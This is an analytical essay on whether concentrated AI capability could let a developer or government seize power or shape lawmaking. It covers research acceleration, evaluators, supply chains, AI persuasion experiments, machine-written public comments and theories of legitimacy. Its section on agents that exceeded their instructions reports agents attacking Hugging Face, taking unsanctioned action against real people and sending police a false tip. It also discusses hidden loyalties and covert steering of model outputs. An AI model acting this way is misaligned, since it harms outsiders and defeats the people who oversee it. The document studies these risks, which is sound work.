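A lead of a few months is worth more if AI has already made the leader's research much faster. In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained twofold speed-up in its own research. But according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a heavily redacted METR investigation published in November found that AI capabilities at the company had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half. The uncertainty range was about 1.3 to 3 times.

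The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look. The bottom of METR's range is well short of twofold, and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, not all of it. If progress doubled and AI caused just over half of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to a little more than 1.5 times its earlier rate. That is close to the estimate of at least 1.5 times that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 in September. But after reading the new report, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

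Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. The acceleration is also much harder to see without Anthropic's unreleased models.

OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, and estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. iXBT reports that frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of that index. That is 17 percent faster, well short of double, though the two estimates cover different periods and perhaps different models.

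Developers' most impressive automation figures measure activity. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". At OpenAI, agents' daily working time per researcher rose from half a working day to 5.7 working days.

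A simple calculation shows why research might still speed up much less. Suppose agents completed 46 percent of a researcher's work, as they do with OpenAI's shorter tasks, and took up none of the researcher's time. The rest would take 54 percent as long as the whole used to, and

1 ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ 1.85

so the researcher would finish 1.85 times as fast. At the 35 percent success rate for longer tasks, the result is 1.54. The real gain could be smaller, because people have to check the agents' work and wait for experiments. It could also be larger, because agents working in parallel can try ideas that nobody would have had time for. OpenAI's researchers say that people still supplied most of the key ideas behind the Astra models.

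By these estimates, a short lead is somewhat more valuable. If rivals had not sped up at all, a three-month lead would be worth six months of progress at the old rate by METR's central estimate, and about four to nine months across its full range. If rivals have sped up just as much, the lead is still worth three months. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so the true figure is probably nearer the lower end.

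### Agents that exceeded their instructions

Several incidents in 2026 suggest that developers do not control their agents reliably enough for a small group to use them in secret. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. AISI found another on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In a third, an AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

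As recently as December 2025, the British government wrote in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. AISI's July incident shows that even a specialist evaluator could not keep its agents within bounds. But AISI gives models more freedom than ordinary users do, with open internet access and some filters off, so the incident doesn't show how often deployed products misbehave.

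OpenAI says that it has largely fixed the problem. After the Hugging Face attack, it built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test around a known incident, ran it on its own product and used the result in a launch announcement. SemiAnalysis used a broader measure and found much worse behaviour. The models it tested broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials.

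These failures make it harder for a developer's executives to use AI for a coup, because a conspiracy needs systems that act only on orders and attract no attention, and these agents attacked strangers uninvited. But the failures don't make the public safer. Instead of refusing harmful work, the agents did it without being asked. An agent that ignores its limits might pursue a conspirator's goal as aggressively as it pursued a test score, and it could also cause serious damage with no conspirator involved.

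Better control of AI models would help with accidents, but it would also remove an obstacle to deliberate misuse. If GPT-6 Astra stays within its instructions, the public depends more on who gives those instructions. Developers could reduce this problem by training models to refuse unlawful orders from anyone, including the developers' own executives, and by letting outsiders verify that the models do so. OpenAI's test measures whether a model stays within its authorised target, not whether it would refuse an unlawful order.

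Hidden loyalties are essentially unmeasured. METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its release but states that its summary does not assess whether the model has any particular alignment properties (METR, 2026). A reassuring result on research ability therefore gives no evidence about whom the model would obey in a crisis.

A developer's staff still have some power to refuse and to speak out. OpenAI and Anthropic employees' worries about unreleased models have reached the press, which suggests that a plot would be hard to keep secret. In OpenAI's survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months to keep their coding agents. People answer hypothetical questions loosely, but if companies made that trade, fewer people would be in a position to notice misuse.

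### Chips, data centres and government customers

No benchmark comparable to a cyber range exists for conversion, so the best available evidence is who owns the resources a developer would need if it turned against a state. Nvidia designs most of the chips, and TSMC makes them, mainly in Taiwan. TSMC's most advanced production depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Google designs its own AI chips but also relies on TSMC to make them. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly used data centres owned by other companies, such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, while Google, Meta and xAI have large ones of their own.

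No developer controls its whole supply chain, and several governments could interrupt it. Doing so would protect better against a long campaign by a developer than a short one, because cutting off new chips would not disable those the developer already has, and running a finished model takes far less computing power than training the next one. To shut those chips down, police or soldiers would have to act at the data centre itself. If a company rents its servers, their owner could also turn them off, but the owner may be a major investor in the company, as Amazon is in Anthropic.

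Evidence about governments' dependence on AI suppliers is mostly anecdotal. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cited reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency for offensive cyber operations. The agency belongs to the Defense Department, which had excluded Anthropic three months earlier. The department may have found the company hard to replace, or the arrangement may have been winding down, since the 180-day period for removing Anthropic's products had not yet ended. If the reports are right, the agency needed Anthropic's staff as well as its software, and it could not easily seize or copy their skill.

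The Pentagon's willingness to exclude Anthropic suggests that officials considered the loss bearable. The 18-day halt of Fable 5 is less informative, because Anthropic had released the model only three days before, so few customers could have come to depend on it. A useful measurement would list the essential services that use each supplier's models, and the time and cost of replacing those models. Without that information, nobody can say with confidence how close a government is to tolerating a breach of the law to keep a system running.

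In the case of a head of government, current measurements don't show how many soldiers' and officials' jobs AI systems could do, or whether those systems would obey a court.

### The capacity of public evaluators

A government can't respond to a dangerous lead or a hidden loyalty it can't detect. The United States has given the job of detecting them to a very small office, formerly called CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The office receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic took in $10 million roughly every two hours in the second quarter of 2026.

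In April the government hired a director for the American centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and in early November the centre still had no permanent leader. It had also stopped publishing its assessments of models. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Others argue that this arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and money. The centre might then be better at supervising companies, but it would be a poor check on a president, since the White House could suppress embarrassing findings.

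Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee approved a bill to put the centre into law. Congress has not enacted it.

For now, the centre gets some of its capacity from private companies. Its first benchmark with Scale AI, a firm that supplies data and tests to AI developers, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for both good and harm. Scale has run about 30 frontier models on it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The questions are not public, so developers can't easily train their models to pass. But Meta bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025, which creates a potential conflict of interest because Scale helps the government assess Meta's rivals.

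The British institute, AISI, is much stronger. It often tests models before launch, and it has the expertise to build something like Zero Energy. Even so, its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the range to remain a challenge for much longer. If the length of cyber tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it will about double during a five-month construction project. AISI can build a harder range, but it may have to start before it knows what the next models can do.

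More staff alone would not solve the problem of access. METR had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 through Anthropic's ordinary software interface, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers therefore learn only what the developer agreed to make public. This doesn't mean that either company changed a conclusion, and confidential access can reveal more than public testing.

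Anthropic has since begun working with evaluators embedded in the company, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). This should help with evaluating internal models, which short tests before release are likely to miss. The Associated Press points out, however, that companies can limit such evaluators' access or do without them. The European Commission can demand access by law, but its AI Office has few staff to make use of that access.

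Although evaluation is weak, courts and police still have powers that work well against open defiance. Checks are weakest at detecting what a developer or a White House wants to keep secret.

### The five conditions in December 2026

The entries below concern a seizure of power, not a developer's escape from a single law.

| Condition | Status | Main evidence | What would change the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
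| Capability | Partly met | Two models took over a hardened simulated network; the best agent completed 12 percent of long professional tasks; government administration is untested | Repeated success against a network with skilled human defenders, or a trial in which AI ran an essential public service without staff |
| Lead | Not met for released models; unmeasured for internal ones | Four companies score within three points of each other on GDPx; an open-weight model matched a frontier model about five months later on cyber tasks | Outside tests of every developer's best internal model that found one of them a year or more ahead |
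| Control by a small group | Not met; hidden loyalties unmeasured | Agents acted outside their authorised scope; employees' concerns reached the press | Independent tests showing that a system reliably obeys a few people, even when they give unlawful orders, and conceals it |
| Conversion | Not met for a developer; partly met for a head of government, who already commands state forces | Developers rely on outside chipmakers and often on rented data centres; governments publish little about their own dependence | Autonomous systems from one supplier in command of a large part of an army or police force, or an essential service that could not run without a single developer |
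| Failure of checks | Partly met | Developers still obey orders, but the US evaluator has $10 million a year and has stopped publishing, and companies control much of the access | A developer or president openly defying a court without consequences would make it met; well-funded, independent evaluators with a legal right to inspect internal models would move it towards not met |

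## Experiments on persuasion, public consultation and legislative drafting

A developer without soldiers or chip factories might still use a highly capable system to influence law by changing what lawmakers hear or write. It could use the system to argue with voters, write letters and formal comments, or supply the software officials use to read those comments and draft rules. Researchers have tested several of these steps separately, and campaigners have already tried some of them on real regulators.

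### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Its four experiments had 6,923 paid online participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Their partner, either an AI model or a person, tried to persuade them, and the researchers did not tell them which it was. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

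| Persuader | Preparation and reward | Shift compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | None; £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice; prizes of up to £1,000 | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice; the same prizes | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research and their choice of issues | 8.3 |
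| The same debaters after coaching | Eight hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 |
| AI | An instruction to persuade with information | about 13 |

None of the 275 online workers and debaters was more persuasive than the AI was on average. The reason seems to be speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. These limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Participants were poor at telling true claims from false ones, and true and false claims were about equally persuasive.

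This advantage matters less where everyone gets the same speaking time, as at a committee hearing. It was also somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue. The AI beat human persuaders by 5.4 points in that group and by 7 points among those who knew relatively little. Legislators and their staff might be even harder to persuade, but the researchers didn't test any.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. A campaign that wanted to influence a vote would therefore have to reach people shortly before it or keep talking to them.

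### Which models persuade best

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were only somewhat more persuasive than smaller ones. A developer with a long lead in model size may therefore not have a long lead in public argument. The researchers had 76,977 British adults discuss one or more of 707 political issues with 19 models and compared their opinions with those of a control group. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points, and using ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points.

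The final stage of training, in which a developer shapes how the model answers, made a bigger difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, apparently of the same size, differed by 3.5 points. Telling a model to use facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which commentators often fear most, added less than half a point on average.

A developer's opponents can use these results too. The researchers took a small model that anyone can download and trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of a dozen replies. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, as much as the older version of GPT-4o. A government or a union could afford to do the same.

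Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30 percent of the AI's claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one and made more false claims. OpenAI's customers could not easily have predicted either change, because the company controls that stage of training.

### From opinion to action

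Changed opinions have little effect on a legislature unless people act on them. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could get people to act. They recruited 14,779 British adults, most of whom talked for a few minutes with a model that urged them to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. In the first experiment, people urged to sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so than people who had a neutral chat. In the second, they were 19.7 points more likely.

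The versions of the AI that changed the most minds did not collect the most signatures. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. AI may therefore help a campaign more by getting supporters to act than by persuading others. But signing a petition is easy, and the same conversation might lead far fewer people to call a legislator or appear at a hearing.

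### Assistants with a political slant

A system can also influence people who think it is only helping them. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant configured to favour one side, and a control group wrote without it. People with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side, and their answers to a later survey also shifted towards that side, though by less.

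*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) tested tasks closer to government work. About 300 Democrats and Republicans formed opinions on political topics, such as covenant marriage, and divided a budget among four areas of public spending. Each had help from a model with a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant. Participants moved towards the model's slant even when it conflicted with their own party's views. The researchers produced a strong slant by adding text to the prompt, which any company that deploys a chatbot can do.

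A chatbot may sway people's political views without being instructed to. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers offered Americans a chatbot that explained political proposals, such as a single public health insurance programme, and gave their pros and cons. People who used it became up to 5 percentage points more likely to share the chatbot's own preference.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens without anyone feeling pushed. Writers accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant determined which suggestions they saw. The study was not designed to prove cause and effect, but the pattern resembles agenda-setting, the channel of company influence that Wei's policy experts mentioned most often.

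None of these participants was drafting a real law. A legislative lawyer has colleagues, party instructions and opposing lobbyists to help correct a slanted draft, but she may have only two hours to finish it.

### Machine-written letters and comments

In the best-known test on actual legislators, in 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner had students write left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, including gun control and taxes, and used them to train GPT-3 to write more. They then sent more than 30,000 emails, some written by students and some by GPT-3, to about 7,100 US state legislators and recorded who replied. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that the response rate for the AI's letters was only 2 percentage points lower overall, with no difference on three of the six issues.

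Newer models write much better than GPT-3, so the gap has probably closed. But a reply is a weak measure of influence, since an office can send a standard answer to a letter it has ignored.

US agencies must publish most proposed regulations, invite public comments and consider them before issuing a final rule. In October 2019 Max Weiss, then a student, used the smallest version of GPT-2 to write comments on an Idaho proposal to change Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* reports that the federal website accepted all 1,001 of his comments, 55 percent of the 1,810 submitted. He then withdrew them. When he asked 108 online workers to tell his comments from real ones, they were right 49.6 percent of the time, no better than guessing.

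Weiss showed that a machine could get comments into the record unnoticed, but he did not test whether agency staff would have spotted them or whether the comments would have affected the decision. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what comments achieve. It draws on 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies over ten years, which AI models matched to changes in the rules. Where an agency had modified a provision, 10.8 percent of the matched comments contained wording that the agency adopted. For newly added provisions, the figure was 26 percent.

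Those percentages cover only comments the researchers could link to a changed provision, so the average comment succeeds much less often. The agency might also have got the same wording from someone else. But the figures suggest that text an agency can adopt is more useful to it than another copy of a form letter.

Current models are not very good at suggesting changes to proposed rules. Spangher and colleagues found that only 18 to 30 percent of models' suggestions matched points that human commenters had made. The suggestions were also more general than the human comments and cited less evidence. Most models' answers favoured government and industry positions. They agreed with up to 68 percent of the claims in government comments but with as few as 26 percent of those from labour unions. Asking the models to write as a particular kind of person didn't remove the skew.

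Arsenault and Kreps (2026), in *Whose voice counts?*, point out that well-resourced groups have long dominated these consultations. AI could help other people understand and answer dense proposals, or it could mainly help the groups that already know how to do so. If unions and ordinary citizens rely on the models that Spangher tested, they may get help that suits the other side better.

### Campaigns aimed at real regulators

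In June 2025 the air-quality board for Los Angeles and its surroundings voted on rules to discourage gas-powered furnaces and water heaters. It had received more than 20,000 emails against them through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". The board normally receives a handful of public comments on an item. It rejected the rules by seven votes to five, according to ZDNet Korea, so two members switching sides would have reversed the result.

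The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) quotes insiders who thought the emails had almost certainly influenced the board. The agency's security team had asked a small sample of senders whether the messages were theirs. Of the five who answered, three said they knew nothing about the emails. CiviClick's chief executive suggested they had forgotten. He also told the newspaper that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, though other clients were using the company's AI to write theirs.

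This widely cited example of AI-generated comments may therefore involve no comments written by AI. The emails also may not explain the vote, because almost 40 local governments and nearly 100 business and community groups opposed the rules too. Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), an opinion article, treats all the emails as fake, but five replies are far too few to show that.

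The same article describes a smaller campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where an industry-linked group used a similar platform, Speak4, to send dozens of comments against clean-air rules. Ten residents said they had not sent the comments submitted in their names. Green (2026) reports in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* that the group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying the rules. In both cases, the more serious charge is that people's names were used without their consent, which doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the comments.

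Campaigners could flood a public consultation with comments long before they had language models. The FCC received about 22 million comments on net neutrality in 2017, and Weiss cites an analysis that found fewer than 4 percent likely to be unique and authentic. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. The broadband industry had paid for a campaign that produced about 8.5 million of them, and a single college student had submitted 7.7 million on the other side. Both sides had much the same tools, and the FCC could learn almost nothing about public opinion from the number of comments.

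Officials often discount such comments. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of federal consultations on AI, also set aside 10,452 comments of less than two pages, most of them from individuals, because earlier work had found that short comments rarely contain much substance. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes instead that agencies count form letters as a sign of public concern but not as independent evidence.

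AI makes both approaches harder because it can word every message differently and make each one as long as the sender likes. A filter strict enough to catch those messages may also exclude comments from real people who asked a chatbot for help. The California air district said it had no clear rule allowing it to exclude AI-written comments. Elected board members may also care more than an agency's lawyers do about how many people seem angry.

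Machine-written comments are not yet everywhere. Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)* describes a check of two recent FCC proceedings with AI-detection software, which flagged very few comments. One of the proceedings had only 61, so it was hardly an attractive target for a mass campaign. (Claude wrote the institute's post.)

### Officials who use AI to read and draft

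On the government side, at least seven federal agencies report using AI to help analyse consultation comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* mentions a generative AI tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and says former officials warn that courts could overturn rules made with such tools. An agency has to explain its reasons, which is difficult if a model sorted the evidence and nobody can reconstruct how.

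Public officials have also begun using AI to draft laws and regulations. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters that ChatGPT had drafted. The councillor who proposed it told his colleagues about ChatGPT's role only after the vote. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Transportation Department planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026) reports that federal employees have used AI in developing regulations for years.

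In each case an official still decides the rule's purpose and signs the result. The model influences the result through choices the official doesn't think to make, such as a definition, an exemption or the order in which a summary presents objections. If a model that summarised comments had the same skew that Spangher found in models that wrote them, it might weaken or omit a union's objection. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but someone who read only the summary couldn't tell if it had.

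### Supplying a tool and steering its output

A vendor can be essential to a campaign to influence the law, and make money from it, without having any say in it. CiviClick provided the database and the software, but the influence belonged to its customer, which chose the cause and could have gone to Speak4 if CiviClick had refused.

A vendor can steer a tool by changing the political content of its output without the customer choosing or noticing the change. A developer can do this through training or through instructions that users never see. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its hidden instructions. The episode showed that a small change can steer a model used by millions, but also that clumsy steering gets caught, since users noticed almost immediately.

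A slight preference for narrower definitions of liability, spread over thousands of drafts, would be much harder to catch. The Transportation Department's plan illustrates the problem, because Google's parent company owns Waymo, whose self-driving cars the department regulates. There is no evidence that Google has shaped Gemini's drafting to suit Waymo, and being caught doing so would hurt the company far more than one favourable rule would help it. But even if Google behaves impeccably, the department would need a way to check.

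An agency could give the same task to models from several developers and compare the drafts, or use a downloaded model that nobody can alter remotely. Comparing drafts won't reveal a slant that all the models share, and most of the models in Spangher's tests leaned the same way. The agency could also publish its prompts and drafts so that outsiders could repeat the exercise.

Hackenburg and colleagues see a related source of power in campaigns. If both sides of an argument use the best models, neither gains much over the other, which protects the public from a rich campaigner. But the companies that supply the models can still decide which positions the models will argue well.

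### From a changed opinion to a changed law

A developer trying to change a law through public opinion would have to succeed at a series of steps, and there is less evidence about the later ones, which have been studied mainly with human campaigners. In *Call Your Legislator* (2015), for example, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would hear from constituents who supported an anti-bullying bill. The contacts raised a legislator's chance of voting for the bill by about 12 percentage points.

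| Link | Best test | Result | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| People discuss politics with the system | Paid surveys | Typical conversations lasted 7 to 14 minutes | How many people would do so unpaid |
| Their opinions change | Persuasion contests by Hackenburg and colleagues | About 13 points at once, 1.9 after five to ten months | The effect when an opposing AI argues back |
| They act | Petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues | 12.8 and 19.7 points more signatures | Actions that take more effort |
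| An official's office responds | Kreps and Kriner's letters | 2 points fewer replies than human letters | Current models, and whether anyone reads the letters |
| A legislator votes differently | Bergan and Cole, with real constituents | About 12 points more support | Constituents recruited by AI, or messages written by it |
| The law changes | No experiment | The California vote fits, but had other possible causes | The whole link |

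Getting voters to talk to a chatbot may be harder than persuading them once they do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) tested chatbots against real campaign videos and found them about equally persuasive once people were paying attention. The researchers estimated that a chatbot might persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaigning, but that campaigns would struggle to get enough voters to talk to one.

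Suppose a developer persuaded 5 percent of adults to have one political conversation with its system, and the effect was as large as in the paid experiments. Months later, average opinion in the country would have moved by

0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 points

on a 100-point scale. Immediately after the conversations the shift would be about 0.65 points. Neither would frighten many legislators, although repeated conversations might add up to more, and a chatbot that people already use every day has less trouble getting their attention.

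Mobilising supporters takes far fewer people. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million residents to get its 20,000 messages, a yield of about 4 percent. If a conversation with AI raised the share who acted by 3.2 points, a quarter of the 12.8-point increase in the first petition experiment, the same outreach would produce about 16,000 more messages. That assumes everyone contacted agreed to talk, and most wouldn't. Opponents could run the same campaign, and a board that received 40,000 emails on each side would probably disregard the totals.

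A slanted drafting tool would avoid nearly all of these obstacles, because only the few people who write and check the text would have to be influenced. This route also has the least direct evidence. Researchers could test it by giving legislative staff a realistic bill to draft, secretly varying the slant of their AI assistant, and having lawyers compare the drafts without knowing which version each person used. The usual colleagues and opponents would also need to review the drafts, to show whether any slant remains after normal scrutiny.

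## When concentrated AI capability would make lawmaking illegitimate

A slanted drafting tool could change a statute without anyone breaking the law. The legislature would have voted, the governor would have signed and the courts would enforce the text. The statute's normative legitimacy would depend on what gives a legislature its right to rule, which philosophers dispute. On some accounts a developer's power over lawmaking is a problem as soon as it exists, while on others it matters only if it makes the law worse.

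A bad law can still be legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that John Rawls thought legitimacy was less demanding than justice, so a government with the right to rule may pass unjust laws. A state can also make one illegitimate decision without losing its general authority. An AI statute that a company secretly wrote for itself would be such a decision, but a president who governed without a legislature would put the whole state's authority in doubt.

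A flaw in a statute's origins does not mean that companies may ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes being justified in enforcing a rule from having the power to create a duty to obey it. A regulator might be justified in forcing a dangerous model off the market even if the statute it relied on created no duty to obey.

### Four accounts of the right to rule

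On democratic accounts, a law's legitimacy depends on how people make it. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano argues that people disagree about how to live together and tend to judge in their own favour. Giving everyone an equal vote, and a fair chance to take part in the debate before it, treats them as equals in a way they can all see. He concludes that a democratic assembly has authority even over citizens who think it is wrong. But that authority comes from treating citizens as equals, so it doesn't extend to taking away a minority's vote or basic liberties.

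Jürgen Habermas puts more weight on argument. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), he holds that a statute is legitimate if all citizens could agree to it in a legally organised process of discussion. He contrasts the power that citizens create by arguing in public with "social power", the ability to get one's way over other people's resistance. On this view, public argument should direct the state, and a company with a lot of social power should not be able to bypass it.

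In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argues that someone has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by working things out yourself. He calls this the "normal justification thesis". For example, a doctor may harm fewer patients by following an official dosing limit than by relying on her own arithmetic.

Raz calls this the service conception of authority, and Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out two further conditions. Getting the right answer on the matter must be more important than deciding for oneself, and the authority must base its directives on its own attempt to weigh its subjects' reasons. In 2006 Raz added that subjects must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, though Kirby shows that this is hard to reconcile with other parts of Raz's work.

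For Philip Pettit, freedom means having no master. A slave whose master is kind and never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that a state is legitimate if its citizens share equally in controlling it. Their control has to be effective and "unconditioned", meaning it doesn't depend on others tolerating it. As a rough test, citizens on the losing side of a decision should be able to regard the loss as tough luck and not as the work of a hostile will.

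For Max Weber, power is legitimate when people believe it is. They may accept a ruler because of tradition, the ruler's charisma or trust in the legality of the rules. Weber thought such belief made a political order more stable than self-interest or habit could. David Beetham objected that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, not simply when people believe it is legitimate. So officials who violate their own public's standards can lose legitimacy before the public notices.

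### A company lobbies openly and wins

Suppose a developer publishes a letter asking for an amendment, its critics reply, and the legislature adopts the amendment. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 is close to this. Defenders of lobbying are right that influencing lawmakers in this way is not the same as ruling. The legislators could have refused, as Connecticut's governor did when CCIA asked for a veto. Others could answer the developer's argument, which Habermas would welcome, and voters can elect legislators who will repeal the amendment, which matters to Pettit. Raz would ask whether the amendment improved the law.

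Christiano's principle of equality applies to debate as well as voting, so unequal access to lawmakers can weaken a law's legitimacy. In Kalla and Broockman's experiment, senior congressional officials were far more available to people they knew to be donors. A public letter is therefore easier to defend than a private meeting that a donation helped to secure. But the difference is one of degree. If unequal access were enough to void a statute, most American laws would be void, including those that restrain AI companies.

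Legislators' inability to say no is a better sign that influence has turned into rule. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, similarly count an AI system as an actor in society, and not just a tool, when others have to arrange their behaviour around it, have to treat its outputs as decisions and cannot easily bypass or override it. A legislature can vote against what a lobbyist wants, but it may be unable to bypass an AI system that runs its tax collection.

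The researchers apply their test to AI systems, which they want to treat as a fourth kind of societal actor alongside people, the state and enterprises. They stress that they are not claiming AI is conscious or should have legal rights. Still, calling AI an actor could make legitimacy harder to judge, since a company could point to the system when citizens ask who made a decision. If a developer can retrain the system or switch it off, the developer holds the power and can already be held to account under the law.

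### Private bodies write the standard

Legislatures often enact a general duty and let a private body fill in the details. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows European standards is presumed to meet many of its duties on high-risk systems. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards at the European Commission's request. A company may comply in another way but then has to show that it has done so, which gives companies a strong reason to follow the standards.

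The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that standards of this type form part of EU law, but standards bodies kept selling them. The court did not find an overriding public interest in free access to them until 2024, in a case about toy safety. A rule that citizens must pay to read has weak legitimacy under every democratic account.

Some AI standards also settle political questions. Engineers can work out how to measure whether a hiring system treats women worse than men, but deciding how much difference is acceptable is a political choice. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned that private standards bodies would make such choices with little democratic control. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that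 55 percent of the 143 members of the main European AI standards committee came from companies or consultancies. Although those members have differing interests, few of them are accountable to voters.

Defenders reply that delegation to private bodies is common. American securities regulators rely on a private board for accounting standards, and many cities copy their building codes from private associations. This is a good reply to the claim that all private rule-making is illegitimate, but it does little to defend a particular scheme, because the familiar schemes differ in who makes the final decision.

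Two American coal cases show the difference between letting private parties set rules and letting them propose rules to a public body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the larger producers and a majority of miners could fix wages and hours for everyone else. The court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", because it gave private parties power over their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the court upheld a scheme in which producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

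But a right to reject is useful only to an agency that understands what it is approving. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and a congressional investigation found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software involved. The agency kept its legal authority throughout. An AI regulator with a few dozen technical staff could easily end up in the same position.

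In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), Christiano proposes that citizens choose society's aims while legislators, officials and experts work out the means. Under this proposal, a private body could design the test for a dangerous capability, while the legislature decided how much danger to accept. California's SB 813 would have let the state approve private certifiers, so much of its legitimacy would have depended on whether the certifiers ended up designing tests or deciding how much danger to accept.

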